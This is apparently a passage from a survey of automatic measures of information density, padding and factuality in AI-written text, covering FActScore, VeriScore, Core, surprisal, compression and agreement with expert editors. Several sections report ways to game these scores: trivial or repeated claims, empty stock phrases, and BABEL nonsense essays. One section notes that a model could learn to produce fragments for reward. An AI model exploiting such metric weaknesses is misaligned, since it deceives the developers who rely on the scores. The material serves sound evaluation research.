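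Rezaii, Walker and Wolff developed *semantic density* in their 2019 psychosis study to detect poverty of content. They represent a sentence as the sum of its word vectors, then search for a small set of word meanings whose vectors add up to nearly the same total. Semantic density is the number of meanings in this set divided by the number of words in the sentence. If several words have similar vectors, as "important" and "significant" do, fewer meanings are needed to reproduce the sentence's vector and its density falls, whereas propositional density would count each adjective in full.

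The study followed 40 people at risk of psychosis. The researchers used speech from 30 of them to build a model that predicted who would develop psychosis, based on low semantic density and frequent talk about voices and sounds. The model was 93% accurate for those 30 people and correct for nine of the other ten, whom the researchers had held back. Because the model also used what people talked about, these results do not show how well density alone predicts psychosis.

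Semantic density is closer to a test for emptiness than coherence is, but it would miss some kinds of padding. It scores each sentence separately, so repeating a dense sentence ten times would not lower the average. A dense sentence about wine would also score well in an answer about bread, because the calculation does not include the question.

### Why an empty answer can score well

Coherence measures give higher scores to text whose sentences are more closely connected, and the easiest way to connect a sentence to the previous one is to repeat the same point. The table below shows this with a simple version of the mean cosine that uses counts of content words instead of LSA vectors.

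| Text | Cosines between neighbours | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| "Yeast eats sugar in the dough. Yeast releases carbon dioxide. Gluten traps the carbon dioxide." | 0.25, 0.50 | 0.38 |
| The same text, followed by "Carbon dioxide is what gluten traps." | 0.25, 0.50, 1.00 | 0.58 |
| "Rising dough is important. Rising dough is fascinating. Rising dough is complex." | 0.67, 0.67 | 0.67 |
| "Yeast eats sugar", three times | 1.00, 1.00 | 1.00 |

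The informative text has the lowest score. Adding a sentence that repeats its last fact raises the mean by more than half, and three sentences that explain nothing score even higher. LSA or sentence embeddings would change the middle values, but the repeated sentence would still score 1, the maximum, because the cosine of any vector with itself is 1. An added sentence raises the mean whenever it is more similar to the previous sentence than neighbouring sentences in the text are on average. Padding that restates the topic usually does this, while new information tends to lower the mean because it requires new words.

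The entity grid records the grammatical roles of entities but not what the entities are. The text about yeast therefore has the same grid as this one: "Rising involves many factors in the process. Rising reflects certain conditions. Context shapes the conditions." "Rising" takes the place of yeast, "factors" of sugar, "process" of dough, "conditions" of carbon dioxide and "context" of gluten. The transition frequencies are also the same, so no choice of weights could give the two texts different scores.

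A text that parses into a tree of relations can be just as empty. "Dough rises because certain factors make it rise" is circular, but it has a main claim, a supporting clause and a "because" to mark the relation between them. A parser that labelled the relation as a cause would be following the rules correctly, because rhetorical structure theory classifies a clause by its intended function, whether or not the clause fulfils it.

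Good results on the shuffle test don't show that a measure can detect empty text, because the two texts in each pair contain exactly the same sentences. A perfect measure of content would give both the same score, and breaking those ties at random would make it right only 50% of the time. The test can't use the sentence about yeast repeated three times, because every shuffled copy is identical to the original. Human grades are more informative in principle, because graders can mark a text down for never making a point. But if they follow instructions and grade only coherence, they should also give a smooth, empty text a high grade.

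### The faults that coherence measures do catch

Coherence measures also handle some forms of padding well, such as digression. In an answer about bread dough, a story about a baker's holiday counts as extra information under conditional entropy, but the mean cosine would fall because the story would have little in common with the sentences around it. A developer who used both measures could catch some padding that either would miss alone.

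Developers can also use cosine scores to detect repetition if they stop treating a higher score as better. Two neighbouring sentences with a cosine close to 1 probably say the same thing. The heart disease texts scored only between 0.177 and 0.242, although the most coherent of them was easy to follow. A program could flag pairs above one threshold as possible repetition and pairs below another as possible digressions. Developers would have to set the thresholds from good answers of the same kind, scored with the same vectors, because typical scores vary with the kind of answer and the vectors used.

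Relations between sentences can show that a text that looks like an argument is really a list of loosely related remarks. Liu and Strube describe an email from the energy company Enron that moves from a hoax to the company's share price and then to a wedding. Human graders gave it low coherence. Llama rated it medium when given only the text, or the text and the shared entities, but low, matching the human graders, when also given the relations. Most of these relations were plain conjunctions, the kind that "and" or "also" would mark. Liu and Strube chose this email to illustrate their method, so it doesn't show how often the relations help. But many padded answers have the same structure, with one general point after another and no causes, contrasts or examples to link them.

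Measures of content also need to be paired with a measure that is sensitive to order. The scrambled variant of Answer A, which begins "Gluten traps it", contains the same facts as the original, so it would get full marks on a count of relevant facts. If a developer rewarded only the number of facts, a model could learn to write disconnected fragments. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Which course?* that language models often struggle with overall consistency and logical flow in long answers, despite their fluency. Their university course on discourse still teaches the entity grid and rhetorical structure theory for analysing such text.

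The mean cosine and the entity grid are less useful for measuring overall flow, because both measure only links between nearby sentences. An answer could move from yeast to beer to pubs to football, with a plausible link at every step. Comparing each sentence with the question as well as with its neighbour would detect this drift, but not an answer that mentioned rising dough in every sentence and never explained why dough rises.

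## Counting distinct claims and measuring information

An answer that stays on topic without explaining anything makes hardly any *claims*, which are short statements that a program can extract and check one at a time. Language models can do this extraction, so researchers can now count claims instead of parts of speech. Most of the resulting tools measure accuracy, though, and need changes to measure content.

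### Extracting and checking claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced a method that many later tools have adapted. It has four steps:

1. A language model splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each.
2. A search finds relevant passages in a source that users trust, such as Wikipedia.
3. A language model decides whether the passages support each claim.
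4. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

The result is the answer's *factual precision*. If $A_y$ is the set of claims in answer $y$ and $C$ is the trusted source,

$$\text{factual precision}(y)=\frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a\in A_y}\mathbb{I}[C\text{ supports }a],$$

where $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise.

Answer A makes about three claims: yeast eats sugar in the dough, yeast releases carbon dioxide, and gluten traps the carbon dioxide. Answer B makes at most one, that rising depends on many factors, and it is trivial. A good encyclopedia would support all four, so both answers have a factual precision of 1. The score cannot tell them apart, but the number of distinct claims per word can:

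| Text | Distinct claims | Words | Claims per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3 | 13 | 0.23 |
| Answer A with "hungry", "busily", "sweet" and "soft" added | 3 | 17 | 0.18 |
| "Yeast makes a gas in the dough, and that gas makes it rise" | 2 | 13 | 0.15 |
| Answer A written twice | 3 | 26 | 0.12 |
| Answer B | 1 | 19 | 0.05 |

This measure falls when someone adds padding, repeats a point or removes detail, whereas propositional density often does not. Unlike semantic idea density, it needs no list of expected content. If the program compares meanings, it can also recognise "Yeast consumes sugar" as a repeat of "Yeast eats sugar", which DEPID-R cannot.

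The rate of claims does not measure whether they are true. Min and colleagues had annotators check biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. ChatGPT's biographies averaged 34.7 claims in about 155 words, or 0.22 claims per word. Those of InstructGPT, an older model, averaged 26.3 in about 111, or 0.24 per word. Both rates are close to Answer A's, but factual precision was 58.3% for ChatGPT and 42.5% for InstructGPT. Precision was also lower near the end of a biography, so the claims a model adds as it keeps writing may be less reliable than its first ones.

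The count also depends on how finely the program splits a sentence. A program that turned every modifier into a claim could find six claims in Answer B, or 0.32 per word: rising is a process, it is important, it is fascinating, it depends on many factors, the factors are different, and the factors are connected. Answer A would score 0.31, even with an extra claim for the sugar being in the dough, so the count would have the same fault as propositional density.

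Real extractors do split sentences this way. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) reports that an earlier tool, SAFE, extracted "3.2 is a number" and "All My Sons has key themes" as claims. SAFE also split one remark about a museum into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place". The paper's own tool, VeriScore, extracts only verifiable claims about a single event or state. It keeps the modifiers inside the claim and ignores advice, opinions and fiction. When three raters compared the two tools' lists, they preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements.

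VeriScore also penalises answers that make too few claims. If an answer has $n$ claims, of which $S$ are supported, its precision is $P=S/n$ and its recall is $R=\min(S/K,1)$. $K$ is the number of supported claims that earns full recall, and the score combines the two:

$$F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}\ \text{ if } S>0,\qquad F_1@K=0\ \text{ if } S=0.$$

With $K=3$, Answer A scores 1. Answer B scores 0.5 if its one claim counts and 0 if VeriScore rejects that claim as too vague to verify. Song and colleagues set $K$ to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models they compared, so if every model became vaguer, $K$ would fall and the scores might not change. *Only Say What You Know* still used the measure in May 2026, setting $K$ in the same way and using GPT-5 to extract and check the claims.

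The score detects missing content better than it detects padding. VeriScore ignores sentences without verifiable claims, so adding five hundred words of vague praise for bread would not lower Answer A's score. Dividing by length would fix this, but only for comparisons within one kind of writing, because a good short story may contain almost no verifiable claims. Song and colleagues found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books, 1.71 in its explanations for laypeople and 0.03 in its short stories.

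An unsupported claim may still be true. When people checked 320 claims against search results, the results supported 55%, contradicted 2.8% and left the rest undecided. An obscure but true claim can therefore count the same as an invented one, which favours answers that stick to obvious facts. The method is also slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), VeriScore takes roughly 100 seconds and about 60 model calls and searches to check a 14-sentence answer, which produces 23 claims on average.

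### Trivial and repeated claims

The easiest way to get high factual precision is to write only what nobody could dispute. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, point out that a biography of Joe Biden could earn a perfect score by repeating "Biden is a human" ten times. They trained two small models to write such biographies. One style used trivial sentences such as "Song Kang has a name", and the other repeated one easy fact in different words. They scored the biographies using FActScore, with and without a filter called Core.

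| Biographies | Factual precision | Factual precision with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, scored 28 points higher with trivial biographies than Mistral did with ordinary ones. Its repetitive biographies scored badly, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can repeat it.

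Core works between extraction and checking. It first tests whether each claim follows from the sentence it came from, since extractors sometimes make mistakes. Next, it gives each claim a weight for how informative it is. This weight depends on a list of statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "X exists" and "X is famous". A model estimates the probability of the claim given each statement $h$ on the list $H$, and the weight comes from the highest of these probabilities:

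$$w_i=\min_{h\in H}\left(-\log P(\text{claim}_i\mid h)\right).$$

Suppose the list for questions about processes includes "X depends on something". If the model gives Answer B's claim a probability of 0.98, the claim's weight is 0.02. If the model gives "Gluten traps carbon dioxide" a probability of 0.05, that claim's weight is 3.0. In practice, Core also drops any claim that a second model classifies as following directly from a statement on the list.

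The program then compares every pair of claims to see whether one entails the other. Finally, it chooses the set of claims with the greatest total weight. With $x_i=1$ for a claim it keeps and $x_i=0$ for one it drops, the problem is

$$\max\sum_i w_i x_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i+x_j\le 1 \text{ whenever claim } i \text{ entails claim } j.$$

Core also requires that at least a fixed share of the chosen claims follow from the sentences they came from. "Michael Collins was the Command Module Pilot for Apollo 11" entails "Michael Collins was a pilot", so Core can keep only one of them. It keeps the longer claim, which has more weight because it is less probable. Core also reduces ten paraphrases of one fact to a single claim. It then checks only the chosen claims for factual accuracy.

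The filter works well against the two tricks it targets, although Mistral's trivial biographies still scored 36.2%, perhaps because some of their statements were not on the list. A person or a model also has to write a new list for each kind of question. The larger limitation for detecting padding is that Core removes filler from the calculation without penalising it, so an answer with one informative, true claim and fifty empty sentences could still score 100%. To measure density, a developer would need to divide the number of claims Core keeps by the length of the whole answer.

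### Which claims matter

FActScore gives every claim equal weight. If someone asks about bread, three true claims about the history of ovens count as much as three about yeast, even though the claims about yeast are more useful to them. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, also weights claims equally. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes VITAL, a set of measures that take importance into account.

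For VITAL, a language model labels each claim in an answer as vital, okay or less important for the question, regardless of whether it is true. The precision measure then covers only the vital claims. Because an answer's claims don't include the facts it omits, VITAL also has recall measures. For these, the model uses documents about the question to list facts that a good answer should contain, and marks some as vital.

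The test of the measures used GPT-4o's answers to 6,733 questions. GPT-4o also edited each answer twice, once to remove the most important piece of information and once to make it wrong. One question was which tribe Geronimo belonged to. The first edit deleted the sentence that named the Apache but kept the praise of his "fierce resistance", and the second changed "Apache" to "Sioux". The table gives the results for questions with a single answer.

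| Measure | Original answer | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual precision, all claims | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Factual precision, vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Expected facts present, all | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Expected facts present, vital | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |
| Answers with an unsupported vital claim | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
| Answers missing a vital fact | 54.3% | 68.1% | 68.5% |

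Ordinary factual precision hardly changed when the answer to the question was missing. Restricting it to vital claims made errors much easier to detect but did not help detect omissions, the fault closest to emptiness. Only the recall measures detected omissions, and vital recall, the share of vital facts included, fell by about half. Even vital recall is weak for checking individual answers, since it also flagged 54.3% of the originals. It was almost useless on open-ended requests, such as a biography, where it flagged 87.2% of the originals and 91.2% of the answers with a key fact missing.

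The results may also overstate how well VITAL works. GPT-4o both chose which fact to remove or falsify and labelled the claims' importance, so its labels may agree with the edits more closely than a human reader's would. The labels are also partly relative to the other claims in an answer. Answers with the key fact missing still had 3.6 claims labelled vital on average, compared with 4.3 for the originals.

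Even when these tools weight claims, they can miss errors because they check each claim separately. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph that blends the lives of two men called Dick Hanley, one in American football and the other in swimming. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the paragraph has a factual precision of 100% even though it doesn't describe a real person.

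### Empty phrases that raise factuality scores

Some factuality measures skip extraction and have a trained model score a whole summary against its source document. Text with no facts can raise these scores. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries. They chose the fragment "the document discusses" and also tried a sentence stating that the summary contained information from the document.

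Replacing a summary with one of these phrases raised its score by more than 0.2 points on average for four measures: SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Adding the phrase to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its factual errors did. In one example, which the researchers say they picked for effect, MiniCheck's score for a false claim about water having "structural memory" rose from 0.005 to 0.49.

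The trained models had presumably learned that phrases like these tend to accompany accurate summaries, much as a reward model can learn that lists accompany good answers. A claim-counting tool could use such a model to check claims, so removing claims with no content before the check, as Core does, should make the check more reliable.

The phrases barely affected GPT-4o-mini, which was prompted to act as a judge. But when Ramprasad and Wallace altered documents to contradict well-known facts, it scored a factually true summary that the document did not support above a supported one in about 3% of cases, compared with 0.2% for unaltered documents. It was apparently relying on prior knowledge instead of the document.

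### Surprisal

Information theory offers a way to measure content without extracting claims. The *surprisal* of a word or token is the negative log probability that a language model gives it in its context. *LLM Review* (2026), a study of creative writing, averages this over all the tokens of a text. For a text of $n$ tokens $w_1,\dots,w_n$,

$$\text{mean surprisal}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}.$$

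Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has one of 10 bits. Many papers instead report *perplexity*, which is 2 raised to the power of the mean surprisal in bits.

In Claude Shannon's theory, an improbable message carries more information because it rules out more alternatives. This quantity, called surprisal, does not depend on whether the message is true or useful. Suppose that after "Yeast eats sugar in the dough and releases carbon", a model assigns "dioxide" a probability of 0.98 and "monoxide" a probability of 0.001. The correct word then carries about 0.03 bits and the wrong one about 10. Typing errors, odd metaphors and changes of subject also have high surprisal. A sentence may have low surprisal either because it is a cliché or because the explanation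 has led up to it clearly.

Researchers have taken high surprisal as a sign of both more and less information. *Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) defines the information density of a caption as its total surprisal, on the grounds that specific descriptions are harder to predict than generic ones. In that study, density rose steadily from one-phrase captions to detailed ones, but total surprisal also rises with length, so padding the captions would produce much the same ordering. Shaib and colleagues used token entropy, the expected surprisal of the next token, and treated a higher average under GPT-2 as a sign of lower density. Developers who filter web pages for training data have also preferred low perplexity, as a sign of clean text. In *propella-1* (2026), Idahl, Droste and colleagues warn that this favours fluent nonsense and penalises valuable but unusual text such as code.

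Comparing surprisal with and without context may resolve part of this ambiguity. *Calibrated Surprise* (2026) compared 20 good literary passages with degraded versions of them. In a few pairs, the degraded version had higher surprisal without context, apparently because of jarring words. But context reduced surprisal by an average of 0.689 bits per token for the good passages and 0.320 for the degraded versions, and the reduction was larger for the good passage in all 20 pairs.

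For answers, this would mean measuring how much the question reduces the surprisal of the answer's words. "Yeast" and "carbon dioxide" should become far more predictable after a question about rising dough, while the words of a story about a baker's holiday should change much less. The measure would therefore give low scores to digressions that plain surprisal counts as information. But it would probably give a high score to an answer that merely restated the question, since the question would make those words more predictable than any others.

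### Even and uneven information

The *uniform information density hypothesis* holds that people tend to spread information evenly over what they say, so that listeners get neither too much at once nor too little. Researchers often measure unevenness as the variance of surprisal across words or sentences. But natural text is not very even. *Is Information Density Uniform when Utterances are Grounded on Perception and Discourse?* (2026) measured jumps in surprisal at the start of new sentences and paragraphs, where writers often introduce new topics. Evenness also doesn't guarantee content, since a text that repeats one predictable remark can be perfectly even.

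In *The Density of Thought* (October 2026), Kalhan, Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked whether models reason better when information is spread evenly across the steps of a solution. They had small models solve 60 school maths problems step by step. They then calculated the mean surprisal of each step, rescaled the values in each solution to run from 0 to 1, and took their variance. Calculation steps were hard to predict and therefore dense, while steps that restated the problem or linked two calculations were sparse.

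When the researchers told a model with 3 billion parameters to write compactly and use symbols, its accuracy fell from 60% to 50%. When they interrupted it mid-step to correct its density, accuracy fell to 8.3%. The first drop amounts to only six problems, so chance could explain it. The second is far too large to be chance, but the interruptions may have confused the model regardless of their content.

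Kalhan and colleagues also report that correct solutions have more even density than wrong ones in conventionally trained models, but less even density in models distilled from reinforcement learning. Their figures do not support this reversal. They subtract the variance of wrong solutions from that of correct ones, so a positive result means that correct solutions were less even. The result was positive for both a conventional model (+0.020) and a distilled model of the same size (+0.013), but they interpret the first as evidence that correct solutions were more even and the second as evidence that they were less even.

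The study is still a useful warning against aiming for the same density everywhere. A sentence like "Now we need the total cost" adds no fact, but it shows the reader, and perhaps the model, what the next calculation is for. Removing every such sentence would make a solution denser but harder to follow. Covington's comparison of economic texts suggested that different audiences need different densities, and different parts of one text seem to as well. A score is therefore most meaningful when compared with the scores of good texts written for the same purpose.

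### Compression ratio

Compression programs provide a cheaper measure of redundancy. The program gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones and by giving common symbols shorter codes. Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026), in *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, define the compression ratio of a text as its compressed size divided by its original size:

$$R(x)=\frac{C(x)}{|x|}.$$

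A lower ratio means more repetition. Some papers, including *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025), invert the fraction, so a higher ratio means more repetition. Readers therefore need to check which version a paper uses.

Hadad and colleagues compared human and model-written continuations of the same texts, all between 466 and 489 words long. The models' texts compressed more. After about 20 sentences, they also became steadily more compressible, while the human texts did not, which is consistent with models repeating themselves more as they go on. Texts that the researchers made by drawing words at random from a vocabulary compressed least of all, so a text that resists compression may still be meaningless.

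Repetitive wording can also carry new content. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) quotes a model-written piece for children about the food chain: "The grass gets eaten by the bunny. The bunny gets eaten by the fox." Gzip could compress the repeated wording, but each sentence adds a different fact about what eats what.

The same study found the opposite of Hadad and colleagues' main result. Its machine-written texts had an average ratio of 0.587 and its human texts 0.541, so the machine text was harder to compress. But the machine text was easier for GPT-2 to predict, with a perplexity of 30.2 compared with 40.0 for the human text. These results can both be right, because gzip uses only repetition within the text, while GPT-2's predictions also reflect which phrases are common in English generally. Gzip therefore can't detect stock phrases in an answer that uses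 them throughout without repeating itself, as Answer B does.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) recommends the compression ratio as a fast measure of repetition, but warns that no conclusion is reliable without accounting for length. Gzip also adds at least 18 bytes of overhead, so compressing Answer A, which has only 78 characters, would make it larger. The ratio works better for finding repetition in long answers, or across many answers from one model, than for judging a single paragraph.

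### Density ratings by language models

A final option is to ask a language model how dense a text is. Idahl and colleagues trained three small models, called propella-1, to label documents so that developers can choose better training data. One of the 18 labels is information density, which has five levels:

| Level | Description |
|---|---|
| Dense | Every sentence adds information, with almost no repetition |
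| Adequate | Most of the content adds something, with reasonable elaboration |
| Moderate | Useful content mixed with noticeable padding |
| Thin | Much of the text adds nothing new |
| Empty | Repetition and meaningless content dominate |

This is closer to what readers mean by padding than any formula in this section, and it is fast. The largest propella-1 model, with 4 billion parameters, labels about 27 documents per second on one H100 chip. However, the rubric still relies mainly on repetition as a sign of emptiness. Answer B repeats nothing, so a model might label it "thin" or "empty", or rate it higher.

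The evidence that propella-1 is reliable is limited. On 3,000 test documents, the largest model's agreement with Gemini 3 Pro was 0.779, where 1 is perfect. This is a weighted average over 17 of the labels, so agreement on density alone may be higher or lower. More importantly, Idahl and colleagues did not compare the labels with human judgements. They acknowledge that propella-1 was trained on labels from large commercial models and may share their biases, in which case high agreement could hide common errors. If those models rate jargon or tidy formatting as substance, propella-1 could do the same and still agree with Gemini.

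Propella-1's density ratings have some outside support. Idahl and colleagues applied propella-1 to Nemotron-CC, a collection of web pages that other classifiers had already sorted into five quality levels. Pages in the higher levels had better density ratings on average, although even the top level contained some pages rated thin. But those classifiers are also models. And propella-1, like semantic density, doesn't use the question as an input, so it cannot measure whether a dense answer is relevant.

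## How well the measures match expert readers, and how to use them as checks

The work on propella-1 did not include a comparison with human readers. Shaib and colleagues had professional copy-editors mark the faults in AI and human writing, then tried to predict the editors' judgments automatically. The editors often disagreed about which texts were bad, and the best automatic method was only moderately better than guessing. Measures this weak can't reliably judge a single answer, but they can help developers compare versions of a model.

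### What the editors marked

The 19 experts who defined AI "slop" for the study worked in fields that included language technology, writing, linguistics and philosophy. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven factual errors, seven repetition and five low density. The researchers sorted the definitions into seven codes. Density, relevance, factuality and coherence have roughly their usual meanings. Structure covers repetition and formulaic patterns, while tone covers wordiness, jargon and unnatural phrasing. Bias covers both one-sidedness and the lack of a point of view where readers expect one, as in a film review that only lists facts.

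Three copy-editors, each with 15 to 30 years' experience, applied these codes to news articles averaging 871 words and answers to search queries averaging 55. People wrote some of the articles, and AI models wrote the rest. For each text, the editor decided whether it was slop, then highlighted and coded the faulty passages. All three read the same 45 articles and 10 answers, which let the researchers measure how well they agreed.

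| Fault | Share of texts with the fault | Agreement (Gwet's AC1) | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | 49.1% | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| Relevance | 69.1% | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Factuality | 30.9% | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Bias | 32.7% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| Structure | 74.5% | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Coherence | 50.9% | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Tone | 70.9% | 0.24 | 0.01 |

Agreement on density looks dependable by one coefficient and poor by the other. Both compare the observed agreement, $p_o$, with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

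$$\text{coefficient}=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

They differ in how they estimate chance. If two editors mark shares $a$ and $b$ of the texts, and $\pi$ is the average of $a$ and $b$, then

$$p_e^{\text{kappa}}=ab+(1-a)(1-b),\qquad p_e^{\text{AC1}}=2\pi(1-\pi).$$

When both editors rarely mark a fault, kappa's estimate of chance agreement approaches 1, because two people who nearly always answer "no" will usually agree by chance. In an extreme case from *Steering Without Breaking* (2026), two annotators gave the same label to 98% of texts and kappa was still near zero. AC1's estimate of chance agreement approaches 0 instead, so it counts the shared "no" answers as real agreement. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a related version of Gwet's coefficient because most of its ratings were the same and kappa was unstable.

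Neither AC1 nor kappa shows whether the editors could recognise thin text. The published density figures for two editors match one editor marking two of the 55 texts as low in density and the other marking three, with one text in common. On those counts, they agreed on 52 texts, which gives an AC1 of 0.94 and a kappa of 0.37, but 51 of those were texts that neither had marked. The third editor marked nearly half of the texts and had an AC1 of only 0.23 and 0.30 with the other two. The overall figure of 0.55 depends heavily on the agreement between two editors who rarely marked a text.

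The editors agreed even less on whether a text was slop, with kappa ranging from −0.12 to 0.11 and AC1 from 0.07 to 0.21. They labeled about 36% of texts as slop, which is common enough that kappa and AC1 should give similar results. Shaib and colleagues' explanation for the low kappas, that slop is uncommon, therefore seems unlikely. Agreement was somewhat better on news, where AC1 reached 0.42.

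The editors agreed more about where the problems were. Depending on the pair, between 64% and 80% of what one editor highlighted overlapped with what the other highlighted. These figures may be too high, because the calculation counts a passage that neither editor highlighted as perfect agreement.

### Why density mattered in news but not in short answers

Shaib and colleagues used regression to find which codes were associated with a verdict of slop. Across all the texts, all seven were, relevance most strongly, followed by density and tone. These associations are partly circular because the editors gave their verdict first and were instructed to highlight faults if they judged a text to be slop. They therefore had a reason to look harder for faults in those texts.

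In the news articles, density was a significant predictor, along with relevance, coherence, tone and bias. In the short answers, the strongest predictors were factual errors and poor structure, and density was not significant. Shaib and colleagues suggest that the answers may have been too short for density to matter. A 55-word answer has little room for padding, and someone asking a question probably cares most about whether the answer is right.

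The short answers also provided much less data, with 192 highlighted passages compared with 1,520 in the news articles. The published percentages imply that the editors found low density in only about one of the short answers that all three read. A fault this rare can't predict much, so the result doesn't show that readers forgive low density in short answers.

### Predicting the verdicts automatically

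Shaib and colleagues used the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well a program predicted the verdicts. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad text gets a worse score than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The researchers trained simple statistical models on several sets of features. The lexical set included word lengths and the share of words that appear only once. The syntactic set included the shares of different parts of speech, the depth of the parse trees and the length of noun phrases. Another set contained existing measures of particular faults, such as surprisal for density and compression ratio for repetition. They found no reliable automatic measure for coherence or relevance, although both codes had predicted the editors' verdicts.

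Syntax alone did best, with an AUROC of 0.64 (±0.06) using logistic regression and 0.68 (±0.09) using a method that first combines overlapping features. Adding the other features to syntax made the predictions worse, perhaps because there were too few texts to learn from so many features. In news alone, however, the existing measures of particular faults predicted better than syntax.

We can learn little about propositional density from these results. CPIDR also counts parts of speech, but it gives every proposition the same positive weight, whereas the statistical models could learn any weights that fitted the verdicts, including negative ones for adjectives. It is also unclear whether the features included propositional density. The paper describes it as one of two ways to measure density, but only the other, surprisal, appears in its list of measures used in the tests.

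The paper assumes that a higher propositional density means more information, but its own example of low density suggests otherwise. The editors' guide illustrates the fault with a sentence about today's "fast-paced modern world" and "the various factors and elements that contribute to our understanding". The full sentence has 33 words. By the simple count used earlier for the bread answers, leaving out the auxiliary "has", it contains 18 propositions:

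- three verbs
- seven adjectives
- one adverb
- four prepositions
- three conjunctions

Its density is therefore 0.55, well above the 0.38 of the informative answer about yeast.

AI judges did no better at matching the editors. Shaib and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same guide as the editors and asked whether each text was slop. GPT-5 labeled 8% of texts as slop, compared with about 35% for the editors, and its agreement with them was close to chance (kappa = 0.01). DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini had similar results. But when they asked GPT-5 to look only for low density, it highlighted low-density passages in every news article, while the editors did so in 32%. The wording of the request seems to greatly affect how strict an AI judge is.

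A kappa of 0.01 looks less damning given how little the editors agreed with one another. If two editors call the same share of texts slop, one editor's verdicts predict the other's with an AUROC of $(1+\kappa)/2$. Even for the pair that agreed most, this is only about 0.56, which is lower than the syntactic features achieved. Improving the program won't help much when the labels are this inconsistent. Readers might agree more often on a narrower question, such as which of two versions of an answer takes more words to say the same thing.

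### Later tests

More recent studies have tested individual measures against expert judgement or other labels, but they don't include propositional density.

*Science or Slop?* (Lee et al., 2026) paired 390 AI-generated scientific papers with human-written papers on the same problem, scored each paper on six faults and averaged the scores. The AI paper had the worse average in 86% of pairs, and the average had an AUROC of 0.854. The measure closest to padding, the share of sentences that mostly copied earlier sections, had an AUROC of 0.727. The best single measure was the share of sections, figures and tables that no other section referred to. Its AUROC of 0.895 was higher than that of the six-score average, so combining measures doesn't always help.

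The labels in this study record who wrote a paper, not whether it was empty. All the human papers had also been accepted at leading venues, which makes the comparison easier than with ordinary human writing. Human-written papers with worse scores tended to get lower reviewer ratings, which is some evidence that the scores also reflect quality.

AI judges have had more success with coherence and relevance in summaries than Shaib and colleagues' results suggest. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) compared two judges with the median expert rating of 320 summaries. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.50 and 0.59 for coherence, and 0.48 and 0.52 for relevance. A summary comes with its source document, so a judge can check one against the other. On fluency, both judges agreed with the experts less than chance would predict. This may be partly because the judges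 were instructed to look for formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

Agreement also depends on whose ratings a study uses. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowdworkers' ratings. The crowdworkers' combined ratings were reliable, so random error doesn't explain the gap. The two groups apparently valued different things, so a claim that a measure "agrees with humans" means little unless it specifies who the raters were.

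### How nonsense essays fooled scoring software

Companies that score students' essays by computer faced a version of this problem years before chatbots. Their software checked for features that usually accompany good writing, such as length and rare words. In 2014, Les Perelman of MIT and three undergraduates built a program called the Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator, or BABEL, to show that an essay could have these features and mean nothing.

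BABEL generates an essay of complete nonsense from up to three keywords. One essay quoted in Perelman's *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (2020) includes the line "Society will always authenticate curriculum; some for assassinations and others to a concession." BABEL's developers took four weekly meetings to build a version that got high scores from all four essay-scoring programs they could access. Business Insider's *This Software Can Write A Grade-A College Paper* reports that one of these programs, MY Access!, gave a BABEL essay 5.4 out of 6.

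Perelman then paid to submit 38 BABEL essays to a practice site for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The site used e-rater, a scoring program from the Educational Testing Service (ETS). Every essay got at least 4 out of 6, and 16 got the top score. Fourteen of those 16 had between 950 and 999 words, just under the site's limit. By contrast, some early scoring programs reportedly gave Lincoln's Gettysburg Address, which has 271 words, only a 2 or 3.

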